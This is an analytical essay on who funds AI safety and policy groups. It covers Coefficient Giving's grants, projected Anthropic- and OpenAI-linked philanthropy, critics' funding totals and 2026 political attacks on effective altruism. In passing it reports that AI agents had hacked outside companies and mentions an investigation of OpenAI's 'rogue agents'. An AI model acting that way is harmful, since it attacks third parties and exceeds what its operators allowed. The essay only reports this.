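Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the organisation committed $168 million to "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding" in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, as much as in all of 2025. The quoted description does not mention policy, so these totals are a poor measure of what think tanks and fellowships receive. Public records can also miss much of the funding, since McAleese had found only $63.6 million in AI safety grants from Open Philanthropy for 2024.

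AI giving seems to have grown faster than even Berger expected. In March 2026 he wrote that it might not increase dramatically that year, because his staff might spend their time creating new organisations that could absorb more money later. By September, it was on course to reach almost three times the 2025 total. Coefficient Giving said it was giving more because it thought AI that transforms the world might arrive within a few years, and because it wanted grantees to be large enough to use the money it expected from new donors.

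Redwood Research, which received $36.6 million in November 2025, is getting more than $70 million for the next two years. Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, is getting $68 million over three years, more than double what it received in the previous four. Jacob Tsimerman, a winner of the Fields Medal in mathematics, got an initial $10 million for an institute meant to interest leading mathematicians in AI safety. Coefficient Giving approved that grant 12 days after the first conversation.

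In the year after it appealed for more donors, Coefficient Giving made its largest AI safety grant yet, $160 million to Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. According to Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is guaranteed and the other $52 million depends on successful hiring and on how much computing power Resolution needs. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder for now, though Resolution hopes to raise money from a mixture of sources once it has results.

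Its staff also explained more openly how they shape grants. They wrote in the May recruitment post that proposals often undergo "some creative steering and reshaping by the investigator". Staff increasingly identify a gap, outline a project to fill it and recruit a founder. Their examples included a scorecard for AI companies and projects to "build and advocate" better tools for reading a model's written reasoning or for checking that parties keep to an agreement on AI.

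These documents are among the best evidence for the claim that the funder directs its grantees. When staff look for a founder to advocate a particular technology, they decide part of the organisation's policy position before it exists. The founder still has to agree with that position, and nothing in the post suggests that staff edit a group's reports or testimony. Berger had warned in March against this kind of direction, which he described as slotting grantees into the funder's vision "almost like subcontractors".

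### The money expected from AI company shares

Coefficient Giving was preparing for donors whose wealth comes from AI. In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff, an executive at the payments company Stripe, estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees would soon hold about $370 billion for philanthropy. If they spent 10 percent a year, they would give away $37 billion annually, which Berger rounded to about $40 billion. That is four or five times what the Gates Foundation gives each year, but less than a tenth of what Americans already give.

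Anthropic sold shares at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, and they began trading on 19 November 2026. The philanthropic money connected with the two companies comes from four main sources.

| Source | Estimated value | Who decides | When money can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, 5% of its shares | $74 billion at $87.64 a share | The company | No timetable |
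| Employees' pledged shares and the company's match | $76 billion at $95 a share | Employees, often through donor-advised funds | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| The seven Anthropic founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | $112 billion at $83 a share | Each founder | Restrictions last up to a year after the listing |
| OpenAI Foundation | About half of all the expected money | The foundation | At least $1 billion planned for 2026 |

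The founders' pledges are the least certain. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing for the listing describes them as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, with no binding dates, amounts or recipients. The employees' money is more certain because about half the staff take part in the donation programme, and the company adds one or three shares for every share they pledge, depending on how long they have worked there. But most of them can't sell or donate the bulk of their shares until spring.

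Little of this money is certain to reach AI policy groups. The Public Benefit Fund will not support lobbying or political giving, according to Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026), in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*, and Anthropic has said little else about what the fund will support. Some donors have different priorities. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that the US Treasury secretary said at least one founder would soon donate to Trump Accounts, a government savings programme for children. Even a small share would matter a great deal, though. One percent of Ransohoff's $37 billion is $370 million a year, slightly more than Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in all of 2025.

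Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford University, thinks the forecast could be far too high. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a public conversation with Berger in July 2026, Reich noted that earlier generations of the very rich gave away about 1 or 1.5 percent of their wealth a year. At that rate, $370 billion in wealth would yield only $4 billion to $6 billion a year in gifts. Reich worried that wealth advisers would persuade young employees to leave their gifts in donor-advised funds, which the law never requires them to empty. Berger replied that such funds seem to pay out around 20 percent a year on average. Reich allowed that the forecast could also be too low, since people who expect AI to soon make the world rich have good reason to give quickly.

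Coefficient Giving is already spending on the assumption that much of the money will come. It wrote in July that its plans depended on "some extremely volatile assets", which it did not name, and that the expected funding might well never arrive.

### Why Anthropic's shareholders are not independent donors

Suppose twenty Anthropic employees each own $50 million in shares and give 2 percent of their holdings to the same think tank every year. The think tank receives $20 million a year, 5 percent of it from each donor. Having twenty donors protects it if one of them changes their mind, but if the share price halves, it loses half its income, just as it would if one donor owned all the shares.

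The value of Anthropic's charitable commitments moves a lot with its share price. Canelakes reports that TechCrunch put the commitments, excluding the founders' pledge, at $156 billion on the first day of trading, when shares were at about $95. Two trading days later, at $87.64, the same shares were worth $144 billion. The $12 billion fall is six times what Coefficient Giving expects to give away in 2026. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* pointed out that if AI shares collapse, the budget for checking AI systems will shrink just as the case for checking them gets stronger.

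The twenty donors also share a financial interest in how the law treats Anthropic. A critic could treat them as a single interested party, though they might well support a law that cost them money, as Moskovitz says he does. The critic would have better grounds than Politico had in 2023, when the main funder's wealth still came mostly from Facebook. New donors of this kind would weaken the claims that the groups share one funder and take direction from it, but would strengthen the claim of financial gain. Critics found that claim the hardest to support against Moskovitz, and it became central to their attacks in 2026.

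The founders' position is even more awkward. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, explains that the seven founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters through a special share. Each founder keeps a say over that share as long as they hold at least 2 percent of their original stock. A founder could therefore give away 98 percent of that stock and still help control the company that an AI law would regulate.

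A donor-advised fund could solve part of the problem by selling donated Anthropic stock and holding cash or an index fund before making grants. Its grants would then no longer depend on Anthropic's value, and the fund would gain nothing in particular from a law that favors the company. Critics could still object to the source of the money, as they do with the Future of Life Institute's cryptocurrency. A donor who kept most of their own shares would also still have a financial interest in such a law.

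Smith called Coefficient Giving "a favorite of Anthropic executives" and one of the two main organisations likely to handle the new money, along with the OpenAI Foundation. Berger told Smith, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." His denial is reasonable as a claim about the future, because he expects well under half of the new philanthropy to follow his organisation's advice. But Good Ventures already has links to Anthropic through the couple's early investment. If Anthropic's employees became Coefficient Giving's main partners, it would have many more donors, but a larger share of its income would depend on one company's fortunes.

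### Reich's objection and Berger's reply

Reich's main criticism would apply even if no donor had a financial interest. He defined large-scale philanthropy as "the direction of private assets toward public influence". He sees it as a form of power, which he thinks people in a democracy should scrutinise rather than be grateful for. The donor also gets a tax break, so other taxpayers help pay for a decision they had no say in. Reich thinks the danger of plutocracy is greatest when philanthropists try to change public policy.

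Berger answered that he sees a billionaire's giving as no different in kind from anyone else's. In his view, a person who gives $100 to charity is acting on a personal idea of a better world and owes the public no justification. He thought Reich asked for too much justification from people who give more. He also argued that philanthropy can help people whom democracies neglect. Children who need a malaria vaccine cannot vote in American elections or pay enough to interest drug companies. People who would move to a city if it had more housing cannot vote for its council.

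Reich accepted that donors act on their moral views, but he asked why this entitled them to tax subsidies and limited accountability. His example was Bill Gates, who saw a documentary about a school curriculum while exercising and decided to try the curriculum in the United States. Reich said that he also has ideas about schools when he exercises, but nobody pilots them.

Berger's reply is stronger for malaria than for AI policy in Washington. The Americans an AI law would affect can vote, and many of them already have strong opinions about AI. He could say that a catastrophe would also harm foreigners and future generations, who have no vote. He has argued elsewhere that AI companies keep the rewards of moving fast while everyone shares the risks, so the market will underfund safety. That is a good reason for someone to fund the work, but it does not justify letting so few people choose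 what Congress hears.

Reich thinks donors should pay for long-term experiments and then ask elected governments to adopt the ones that work. A think tank that publishes its research and leaves the decision to Congress comes fairly close to this. Paying staff in the Senate offices that write the law is harder to defend on the same grounds, even when the senators ask for the help.

Reich nevertheless advised the newly rich to consider giving through Coefficient Giving. He has found that wealthy people in Silicon Valley want to give effectively, spend their money within their lifetimes and avoid hiring a large staff, but can usually manage only two of the three. Giving through an organisation that already has the staff lets them do all three. Both speakers had ties to the organisation. Reich sat on GiveWell's board when Open Philanthropy became independent, and Coefficient Giving helps fund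 Asterisk, the magazine that hosted them.

Reich's solution would have a drawback for AI policy, because the same grantmakers would be choosing groups on behalf of many more wealthy donors. A think tank could then truthfully list fifty donors and still lose most of its income if one Coefficient Giving employee decided against renewing its grant.

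## Public grant records and the totals critics build from them

Outsiders can trace most of these grants because the funder publishes them. Critics add up the entries, and their totals have grown from half a billion dollars at the end of 2023 to more than $1 billion by 2025 and $2.879 billion in October 2026. Much of that growth is real, but some of it comes from changes in what the critics count.

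### What an entry in the database shows

In its early years, Open Philanthropy wrote in depth about most of its grants, including its reservations about them. Its *Why we don't write in detail about every grant* explains that it did so because philanthropists usually make decisions in private, where nobody else can criticize them or learn from their mistakes.

Full write-ups stopped being the default in September 2016. In *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that two blog posts about AI risk had taken him more than 70 hours and still gave only a broad outline of the case. He added that general readers seldom had enough context to offer useful criticism, and that publishing a grantee's plans could help "people with directly opposing goals" anticipate them, especially in policy work. He said he would use the word "transparency" less because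 it suggested that the funder published everything.

Many of Open Philanthropy's more recent grant entries give little more than the recipient, amount, date and cause. Its 2019 write-up of its first grant to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) listed its doubts, including the risk that CSET might prompt premature regulation. Its two-sentence entry for a $10.7 million grant to Redwood Research in 2022 said that the money was for general support and that Redwood worked on aligning advanced AI with human interests. Readers can check the CSET entry against what happened later, but they can use the Redwood entry for little except calculating grant totals.

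The longer entries are public statements rather than internal records. According to Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages*, communications staff drafted the text, the employee who had investigated the grant approved the draft, and the grantee sometimes reviewed it. The memo that persuaded Good Ventures to fund the grant stayed private.

Each of Coefficient Giving's funds now has its own database. *Our Process for Publishing Grants* says these contain the "vast majority" of grants, usually within a few months. Staff may leave out a grant if publishing it would put the recipient at risk or make its work much less effective, especially in "sensitive political or legal environments". In its privacy policy, Coefficient Giving says only that the funds publish "many grants". The exception to publication fits an advocacy group in Washington better than a mathematics institute,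 so the records may be least complete for the groups that critics care about most.

Nobody outside the organisation knows how much grant money is missing from the public records. *AI safety funder bulletin* counted 226 AI safety grants for 2025 in the databases, worth about $400 million, but could not determine the value of the unpublished grants. Counts made soon after a grant year can also be far too low, as McAleese's count for 2024 may have been.

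A complete list of grants would still not show what other donors gave to the same groups, or Moskovitz and Tuna's political giving, which critics find in election filings and news reports. InfluenceWatch's hostile profile lists some of that political giving, including the $5 million that the couple promised in 2016 to each of two Democratic-aligned committees, the League of Conservation Voters Victory Fund and Our Future PAC. InfluenceWatch also counts 998 grants worth $1.17 billion by September 2020, but concedes that the recipients "tend to be politically non-partisan".

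The databases also omit rejected proposals, which are some of the best evidence of a donor's influence. Readers could not have learned from the list of grants that Good Ventures was reluctant to fund some right-of-center advocacy. That became public because Luke Muehlhauser mentioned it in an online discussion.

### From half a billion dollars to the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, has produced the best-known totals. In a December 2023 Techdirt review of the year's debate about AI, she wrote that effective altruism organisations had put half a billion dollars into "AI existential risk" since 2014. She used the funders' own websites and two sites that compile donations, OpenBook and Vipul Naik's donation list. Most of the money came from Open Philanthropy, and the rest from funders such as the Survival and Flourishing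 Fund, the FTX Future Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund. Her total excluded funding for work on jobs, privacy and fairness.

This total was plausible, since McAleese's separate count of the same kinds of grants, from four large funds, came to about $431 million. Weiss-Blatt also quoted the psychologist Steven Pinker, who said that half a billion dollars spent on malaria could have saved 100,000 lives. Pinker's objection is to the choice of cause and doesn't depend on whether the grantees had any contact with one another.

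The article was less reliable about individual groups. It said Elon Musk had supplied nearly 90 percent of the Future of Life Institute's funds, leaving out Vitalik Buterin's far larger gift of cryptocurrency. Weiss-Blatt later wrote in a post on X, saved in the bookmark collection *Test Information Space*, that her totals of $500 million and $883 million had both left out the institute's $665 million. She put the corrected totals at about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion.

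The correction raised the smaller total above $1 billion, but it counted the tokens at their paper value. Counting the roughly $500 million the institute received for them would make the totals about $1 billion and $1.4 billion. Both totals also include the whole gift as money already devoted to AI, though the institute also works on other risks and had spent only part of the gift.

In November 2025, the White House adviser David Sacks made a larger claim about the billion dollars. He said a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had used "propaganda money" to manufacture public distrust of AI, as Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*. He cited polling in which 83 percent of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 percent in the United States.

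Sacks had a reasonable source for the amount of money, but the polls do not show that the money changed anyone's mind. China and the United States differ in their media, politics and recent economic history, any of which could affect how people feel about a new technology. Better evidence would come from comparing American opinion before and after a particular campaign, or people who saw the campaign with people who did not. The money also did not all go to campaigns, since Open Philanthropy's early grants included $30 million to OpenAI.

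Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, while the billionaires talk about other dangers. If he is right, a billion dollars of propaganda about extinction mostly failed to make people worry about it. A spokesperson for Open Philanthropy replied that the organization supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" and that leaders across the political spectrum shared its view of the risks.

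### Taking the $2.879 billion apart

Weiss-Blatt's October 2026 article, "Nearly $3 Billion: Mapping the Money Behind the AI Existential Risk Ecosystem", gives a total of $2.879 billion, of which Coefficient Giving accounts for $2.034 billion, or about 71 percent. The total adds together past grants, transfers between organisations, advisers' recommendations and projections for 2026. She left out another $868.4 million because she considered it uncertain.

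Only the past grants are clearly money a group has received. Open Philanthropy paid for most of CSET, and CSET later committed money to FAR.AI, so a total that includes both transfers may count the same dollars twice. Recommended grants may never be made, because the donor can say no. Muehlhauser wrote in 2024 that outside donors declined most of his team's recommendations.

Projections are even less certain. *AI safety funder bulletin* projects that the OpenAI Foundation will give $250 million to AI safety in 2026, based on $130 million in grants announced so far and a plan to give $1 billion across all causes. It also projects that Macroscopic, a Swiss funder, will go from $30 million to $100 million, based on a statement in a job advertisement.

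Coefficient Giving's part of the total seems to depend heavily on its expected 2026 commitments. The wiki entry *Coefficient Giving* puts its AI safety grants from 2017 to 2024 at $336 million, and the organisation reports $351 million for 2025. Together they come to less than $700 million, about a third of the amount Weiss-Blatt attributes to it. The $1 billion or more that it expected to commit in 2026 would close most of the gap, and a broader definition of AI safety could explain the rest.

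Removing $1 billion of Coefficient Giving's projected grants would reduce the total to about $1.9 billion and Coefficient Giving's share to 55 percent. But a fair recount would also remove the other funders' projections, which would raise that share again. The bulletin's figures put Coefficient Giving's share at about 72 percent for 2025 and 56 percent for 2026. The projections increase the total without making the field look more dependent on one funder.

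Someone in Congress who wants to know who pays for AI policy advice needs a much narrower count, limited to money already promised or paid to policy groups in the United States. No public list sorts grants this way, but the records of CSET, RAND, CNAS and the Horizon fellowship give a rough idea. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures awarded these four about $174 million before 2026, which is 6 percent of Weiss-Blatt's total. Other donors gave them between about $27 million and $85 million for the same work. The range is wide because CSET reports gifts in bands.

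| Basis of the count | Total | Coefficient Giving or Good Ventures | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weiss-Blatt's total, October 2026 | $2.879 billion | $2.034 billion | 71% |
| The same, plus the $868.4 million she left out | $3.747 billion | $2.034–2.902 billion | 54–77% |
| AI safety grants of all kinds in 2025, from the bulletin | About $550 million | $400 million | About 72% |
| Grants before 2026 to CSET, RAND, CNAS and Horizon | $201–258 million | $174 million | 67–87% |
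| The same, plus the Future of Life Institute's spending, 2021–2025 | $303–361 million | $174 million | 48–57% |

The narrower count cuts the total by more than 90 percent, but the main funder's share stays high. That share could exceed 90 percent if the $14 million that reached Horizon through donor-advised funds also came from Moskovitz and Tuna. It falls to around half if the Future of Life Institute counts as a policy group. The last row leaves out the institute's large transfers to other charities in 2022.

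Reporters looked into these four institutions largely because of their links to Open Philanthropy, so the share is probably too high for policy groups in general. The total is certainly too low, because it leaves out many smaller groups. RAND's money includes $10 million for biosecurity and $10 million for testing AI systems, and someone could reasonably exclude both.

Much of the remaining money pays for technical research. The $160 million that Resolution announced in July 2026 is nearly as much as the $174 million that Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures awarded to the four policy institutions. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) put the commitment at about four times what Musk gave OpenAI when it launched as a nonprofit. Counting research funding as money spent on influencing Congress is misleading, even if a critic thinks the research is worthless.

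The headline figure is the weakest part of Weiss-Blatt's case, because counting only policy groups reduces it to a tenth of its size. Her finding that one funder supplies most of the money holds under nearly every way of counting.

### What payments can show about direction

According to Roytburg, Weiss-Blatt's map has hundreds of entries, from university laboratories to blogs, and Weiss-Blatt concludes that they are not a grassroots movement but "a top down one". Adelstein called the reality "more fragmented and less sinister". The main dispute is over what "top down" means. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a handbook chapter by Campos and Schiff, also treats the donors and their grantees as a system, describing "a philanthropic ecosystem at the forefront of AI".

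Grant records are good evidence that a few donors decided which groups would grow. They show how early Open Philanthropy's grants came and how much larger they were than anyone else's. But they cannot show that donors decide what the groups recommend, because a payment looks the same whether the recipient changed its mind for the money or had already held the same view for years.

One way to tell these explanations apart is to look at people without grants. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, and 72 percent wanted more priority for safety research. Alexander was answering the theory that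 AI companies invented the danger to raise their share prices, but the survey is also relevant to claims about philanthropists. If researchers without a grant commonly have the same worry, a grant is a poor explanation for it.

The survey's finding of agreement about the danger is weak evidence of where a group's policies came from, because someone can fear extinction and still oppose licensing or export controls. Donors can also amplify a view they did not create, since a few fellows in the right offices have more effect on a Senate bill than a thousand worried academics.

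The maps would be more useful if they showed dates as well as donors, recipients and amounts, because readers could then tell whether a group took a position before or after it was funded. If a group changed its recommendations soon after its first grant, that would be worth investigating. At RAND, however, Jeff Alstott had apparently developed his licensing plan before the institution could have spent much of Open Philanthropy's money.

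Even a dated map built from grant records would miss some influence. *DC vs. Silicon Valley* quotes an AI and biosecurity researcher in Washington who thought policymakers had come to assume that AI threatened human existence without asking whether it did. The researcher spoke anonymously "to avoid losing funding". This is only one person's account, and the anonymity hides who funded the researcher. But fear of losing funding could change what Congress hears without any donor giving an instruction.

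爱范儿's *Anthropic大瓜被扒出* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology outlet, describes the map that Kevin Bass posted on X in September 2026, with supporting files on GitHub. Nearly six million people saw the post within about a day. Readers could use the files to check the payments, but they had to judge for themselves whether the payments amounted to the scheme Bass described.

### Whether critics punish openness

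Defenders of AI safety groups complain that the attention is unfair. Open Philanthropy published its grants and became the subject of many funding maps, while the public doesn't know who funds some of the groups that attack it.

In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) gives the most detailed version of this complaint. Johnston collected more than 10,000 posts on X and sorted them into nine lines of attack, including claims that effective altruism is a "doomer cult" and that AI safety belongs to the "woke left". Much of the activity came from accounts tied to the White House, the AI industry and its political groups, including Innovation Council Action and Alliance for the Future. Johnston calls Alliance for the Future a "dark-money group", meaning that its donors are not public. Commentators with no known industry ties, including some on the left, also posted heavily,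 so hidden money cannot explain the whole backlash.

Open Philanthropy's transparency gave critics some of their best material. Its recruitment posts showed that it had looked for fellows who shared its priorities, which a more private donor would never have published. Karnofsky had seen this risk in 2016.

But Good Ventures would have been noticed even if it had been secretive. American private foundations must list their grants in annual tax returns, and sites such as Grantable build their records from these. Without Open Philanthropy's database, reporters would still have found most of the grants a year or two later, and the funder would have lost the chance to explain them. The Future of Life Institute, whose money never appeared in that database, ended up on the same lists of donors. Good Ventures could have hidden more by giving only through donor-advised funds.

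The opposing side also discloses more about its funding than the complaint suggests. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes much AI regulation, started with more than $100 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. Election law requires super PACs to report their donors, so the public could also see in October 2026 that Leading the Future had received no new donations in the previous quarter.

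Molly White, who built a public tracker of AI election spending, found in election filings that two AI super PACs had spent nearly $10 million on opposite sides of one New York congressional primary. Think Big, part of the Leading the Future network, spent $6.3 million to defeat Alex Bores, a candidate who wanted to regulate technology. Jobs and Democracy PAC, which Anthropic backs through another network, spent around $3.5 million to support him.

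Disclosure depends more on the type of organisation than on its view of AI. A super PAC has to name its donors, but an advocacy nonprofit usually does not. A donor-advised fund can hide the source of a gift to groups on either side of the AI debate. Horizon has received millions of dollars from donors the public cannot identify. Horizon's defenders can hardly object to anonymous money on principle unless they also want it to name those donors.

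*Who Funds the Watchdogs* also argues for scrutinising AI safety groups regardless of what their opponents disclose, using the example of SaferAI, a group that rates AI companies. SaferAI's main funder, Jaan Tallinn, was an early investor in Anthropic and is an observer on Anthropic's board. An Anthropic researcher advises SaferAI on projects that include its rating method, and SaferAI publishes no policy on conflicts of interest. The article accepts that the ratings are "not simply friendly", since they include three downgrades. It argues that a similar arrangement in drug research would require disclosure whatever the findings, but no regulator requires it in AI safety.

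This argument is more convincing than the complaint about unequal treatment. A senator deciding how much to trust a think tank needs to know who pays for it, and a rival group's secrecy does not change that. The same standard would require Alliance for the Future to name its donors. Johnston accepts the general point, writing that "any powerful interest group deserves skepticism".

Coefficient Giving could meet more of this standard without exposing a vulnerable grantee by publishing, for each fund and year, the number and total value of the grants it leaves out of the database. Outsiders would then know whether the missing grants make up 2 percent or 30 percent of its AI policy money.

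## 2026: the attack moves from Moskovitz to Anthropic

Critics had usually traced the money behind AI safety groups only as far as Dustin Moskovitz. In September 2026, several of them traced it to the stake in Anthropic that he and Cari Tuna had acquired in 2021. They argued that the groups served Anthropic and that the couple's foundation merely passed the company's wealth on to them. The argument spread fast because Anthropic was by then openly quarreling with the Trump administration.

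### From a resignation to a White House memo

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" (Huamani 2026, *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*). By 25 September his thread had 173 million views, according to Johnston. That was more than OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra had when 爱范儿 compared the two a few days earlier.

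Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier", and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis also called for slower development. Coxon had a receptive audience because AI agents had recently hacked outside companies and more than 1,000 employees of AI laboratories had endorsed a slower pace in July. Johnston cites polling by Blue Rose Research suggesting that public attention to AI rose more in a week than in the past year.

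*This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Trump told Nvidia's Jensen Huang on 14 September, "The whole thing is a hoax." The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and the White House reposted it. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission, according to *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026). By 17 September, *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) was describing effective altruists as the administration's chosen enemy.

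The administration feared that regulation would help China and that a slowdown would sink a stock market propped up by AI shares. Attacking effective altruism (EA) let officials discredit concerns about AI without having to rebut them. In a 2024 survey that Forlini cites, 70 percent of the movement's members described themselves as left-leaning, which made the movement a convenient opponent. The campaign does not seem to have reduced public fear of AI. Forlini reports a Politico poll in which 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and thinks hostility to AI grew after the attacks began.

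On 17 September the Washington Examiner said that "allies" of Anthropic backed organisations warning about AI (Crozier, 2026, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*). In a loose sense, "allies" can include both a company executive and an early investor who now wants the company to slow down, but a grant from that investor is not a payment from Anthropic.

A week later, *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported on a memo circulating inside the White House, written by a political adviser to Trump who does not work there. The adviser claimed that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and that it puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". They also named Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, among the people who built the movement's network. Daniela's husband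 had once led a philanthropy concerned with AI safety. The adviser called these ties "The Anthropic knot".

The husband is Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), so the marriage is the memo's link to that funder. Politico had reported the same marriage in 2023 as one of Open Philanthropy's ties to the AI industry, but the memo used it against Anthropic instead of the funder.

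Calling Amodei a founder of the movement is an exaggeration. Forlini traces it to two Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, who in 2009 started a pledge to give 10 percent of one's income to effective charities. But the adviser had some basis for linking Amodei to the movement. Pollard reports that Jared Kaplan, another Anthropic founder, recalled a car ride with Amodei when both were doctoral students. They spent it discussing how to investigate which charitable causes "could do the most good".

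Altman, Hassabis and Musk had also called for a slowdown, but none became the face of "doomerism". Sources told Curi and Caputo that Trump's allies saw Amodei as an easy foil because of his politics and his focus on safety. Anthropic had already fallen out badly with the administration that year, and officials had advised against a meeting with Trump because "Dario's a little too weird". Musk fared better, and a photograph published with Talking Points Memo's *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?* shows him beside Trump outside the West Wing on 29 September, after a meeting about AI.

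Moskovitz was still a target, and Fox News ran its article on his "network" the same month. But critics now presented him as one link in a longer chain that ended with Anthropic, which was far better known than he was.

### How the money is supposed to go round

The fullest version of the financial argument is a post that Bass put on X on 14 September. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who has long scoffed at talk of AI doom, shared it. Bass wrote that Anthropic had built "a regulatory capture machine that cannot be turned off". The machine, as he described it, has four stages:

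1. Anthropic's shares rise. Good Ventures holds some of them, so it has more to give away.
2. Its money supports METR's evaluations of AI models and the Tarbell Center's work on AI journalism.
3. The journalism frightens people, who then demand evaluators and regulation.
4. The publicity and the regulation help Anthropic, and its shares rise again.

Bass argues that METR, Tarbell and the rest have too much to lose if Anthropic fails, so neither the company nor anyone else can trust them to judge it. This argument doesn't require anyone to take orders, which makes it cleverer than the one Politico's sources made in 2023. Theirs required someone at Open Philanthropy to steer fellows towards a licensing plan.

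The second stage is weaker than Bass made it sound. His own wording doesn't link Good Ventures directly to METR. He wrote that if Anthropic collapsed, "many of the organizations that fund METR" would collapse too. A few lines later he described METR as "on Anthropic's payroll", but he described no payment from Anthropic to METR.

METR and Tarbell are also absent from the fifty or so largest grants in Kindora's *Good Ventures Foundation*, a profile built from the foundation's tax return. The smallest grant listed is about $1.5 million, and the list would not show smaller grants to either group or grants through one of Coefficient Giving's other bodies. It does include plenty of AI safety work, such as $3 million to the ARC Research Institute, $2.5 million to the Centre for the Governance of AI and over $4.5 million to MATS, which trains safety researchers. Tarbell has also taken money from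 the Future of Life Institute, which refuses donations from Anthropic, so its funding does not all come from Anthropic stock.

A better objection to METR's position has little to do with Moskovitz. Bass noted that Amodei had proposed METR as an outside evaluator of Anthropic's models. An evaluator recommended by the company it examines has some reason to stay on good terms with that company, whoever funds it. Financial auditors have a worse version of this problem because the companies they audit pay them directly, but the law addresses it through licences, liability and inspections. AI evaluators are subject to nothing comparable, which would be worth fixing even if Good Ventures sold all its shares.

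For the third stage, Bass needed evidence that grant-funded journalism moved public opinion. He listed outlets that had run Tarbell-backed work, including The Verge, Science, the Los Angeles Times and Time. Editors at those outlets decide what to print, although a grant can affect which reporters have time to write about AI. But the sharp rise in public attention came after one employee, Jacob Coxon, resigned. Bass answered that Coxon was a product of the same machine ("That's what Jacob Coxon is"), though the post contains no evidence that a grantee had paid or prompted him.

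The fourth stage of the argument comes closest to being impossible to refute. If groups praise Anthropic's caution, they help its reputation. If they attack the company as dangerous, Bass can say that they are advertising how powerful its models are. The post doesn't describe anything a safety group could do that would count against the theory.

Curi and Caputo thought the administration's attacks were a worry for investors as Anthropic prepared to sell shares, so Amodei's warnings hurt the company politically. But Anthropic put apocalyptic warnings in its filing for the sale and still had the largest public offering on record. The warnings do not appear to have mattered much to investors.

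The suspicion of regulatory capture has more evidence behind it when it is directed at Anthropic itself. In the autumn somebody leaked a draft AI bill that Anthropic had written. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the draft was a variation on an existing proposal, the Frontier Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others, and it would have overridden a good deal of state law. A company that writes its own regulation deserves suspicion. But Mowshowitz, whose blog is widely read among people who worry about AI risk, thought the draft was not clearly better than passing nothing. That criticism would be surprising if the safety movement were Anthropic's lobbying arm.

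### What Good Ventures owns

Bass said that Good Ventures' Anthropic shares were worth $500 million early in 2025 and more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later, and that they made up most of the foundation's portfolio. Both valuations are plausible, but public evidence doesn't confirm either of them or show that Good Ventures holds the shares.

The best reporting is the New York Times article that Jacobine quotes at length, which puts the current value of the stake the couple gave to an unnamed nonprofit at "billions of dollars". Good Ventures, the couple's own foundation, is the obvious candidate, but several other bodies in Coefficient Giving's structure could hold shares.

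| Source | What it gives | Value of the stake | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProPublica, from tax data | Good Ventures' total assets in June 2024: $7.94 billion | None | The transfer came later |
| New York Times, quoted by Jacobine | Whole stake moved to a nonprofit in early 2025 | "Billions" | The nonprofit is unnamed |
| Longterm Wiki | Stake of 0.8–2.5 percent of Anthropic | $12–37.5 billion at the $1.5 trillion listing value | An estimate, and new shares will have diluted it |
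| Bass | $500 million in early 2025 | Over $7.7 billion by September 2026 | His own calculation |

Longterm Wiki also differs from the Times in reporting that Moskovitz moved a $500 million portion of the stake in November 2025. The Times reports that the couple moved all of it early that year. The transfer may only have become public in November, but if the wiki is right about the portion, Moskovitz could still own Anthropic shares himself. The Times is the better source on what was transferred because its account came from the couple's spokesman, though he is hardly disinterested.

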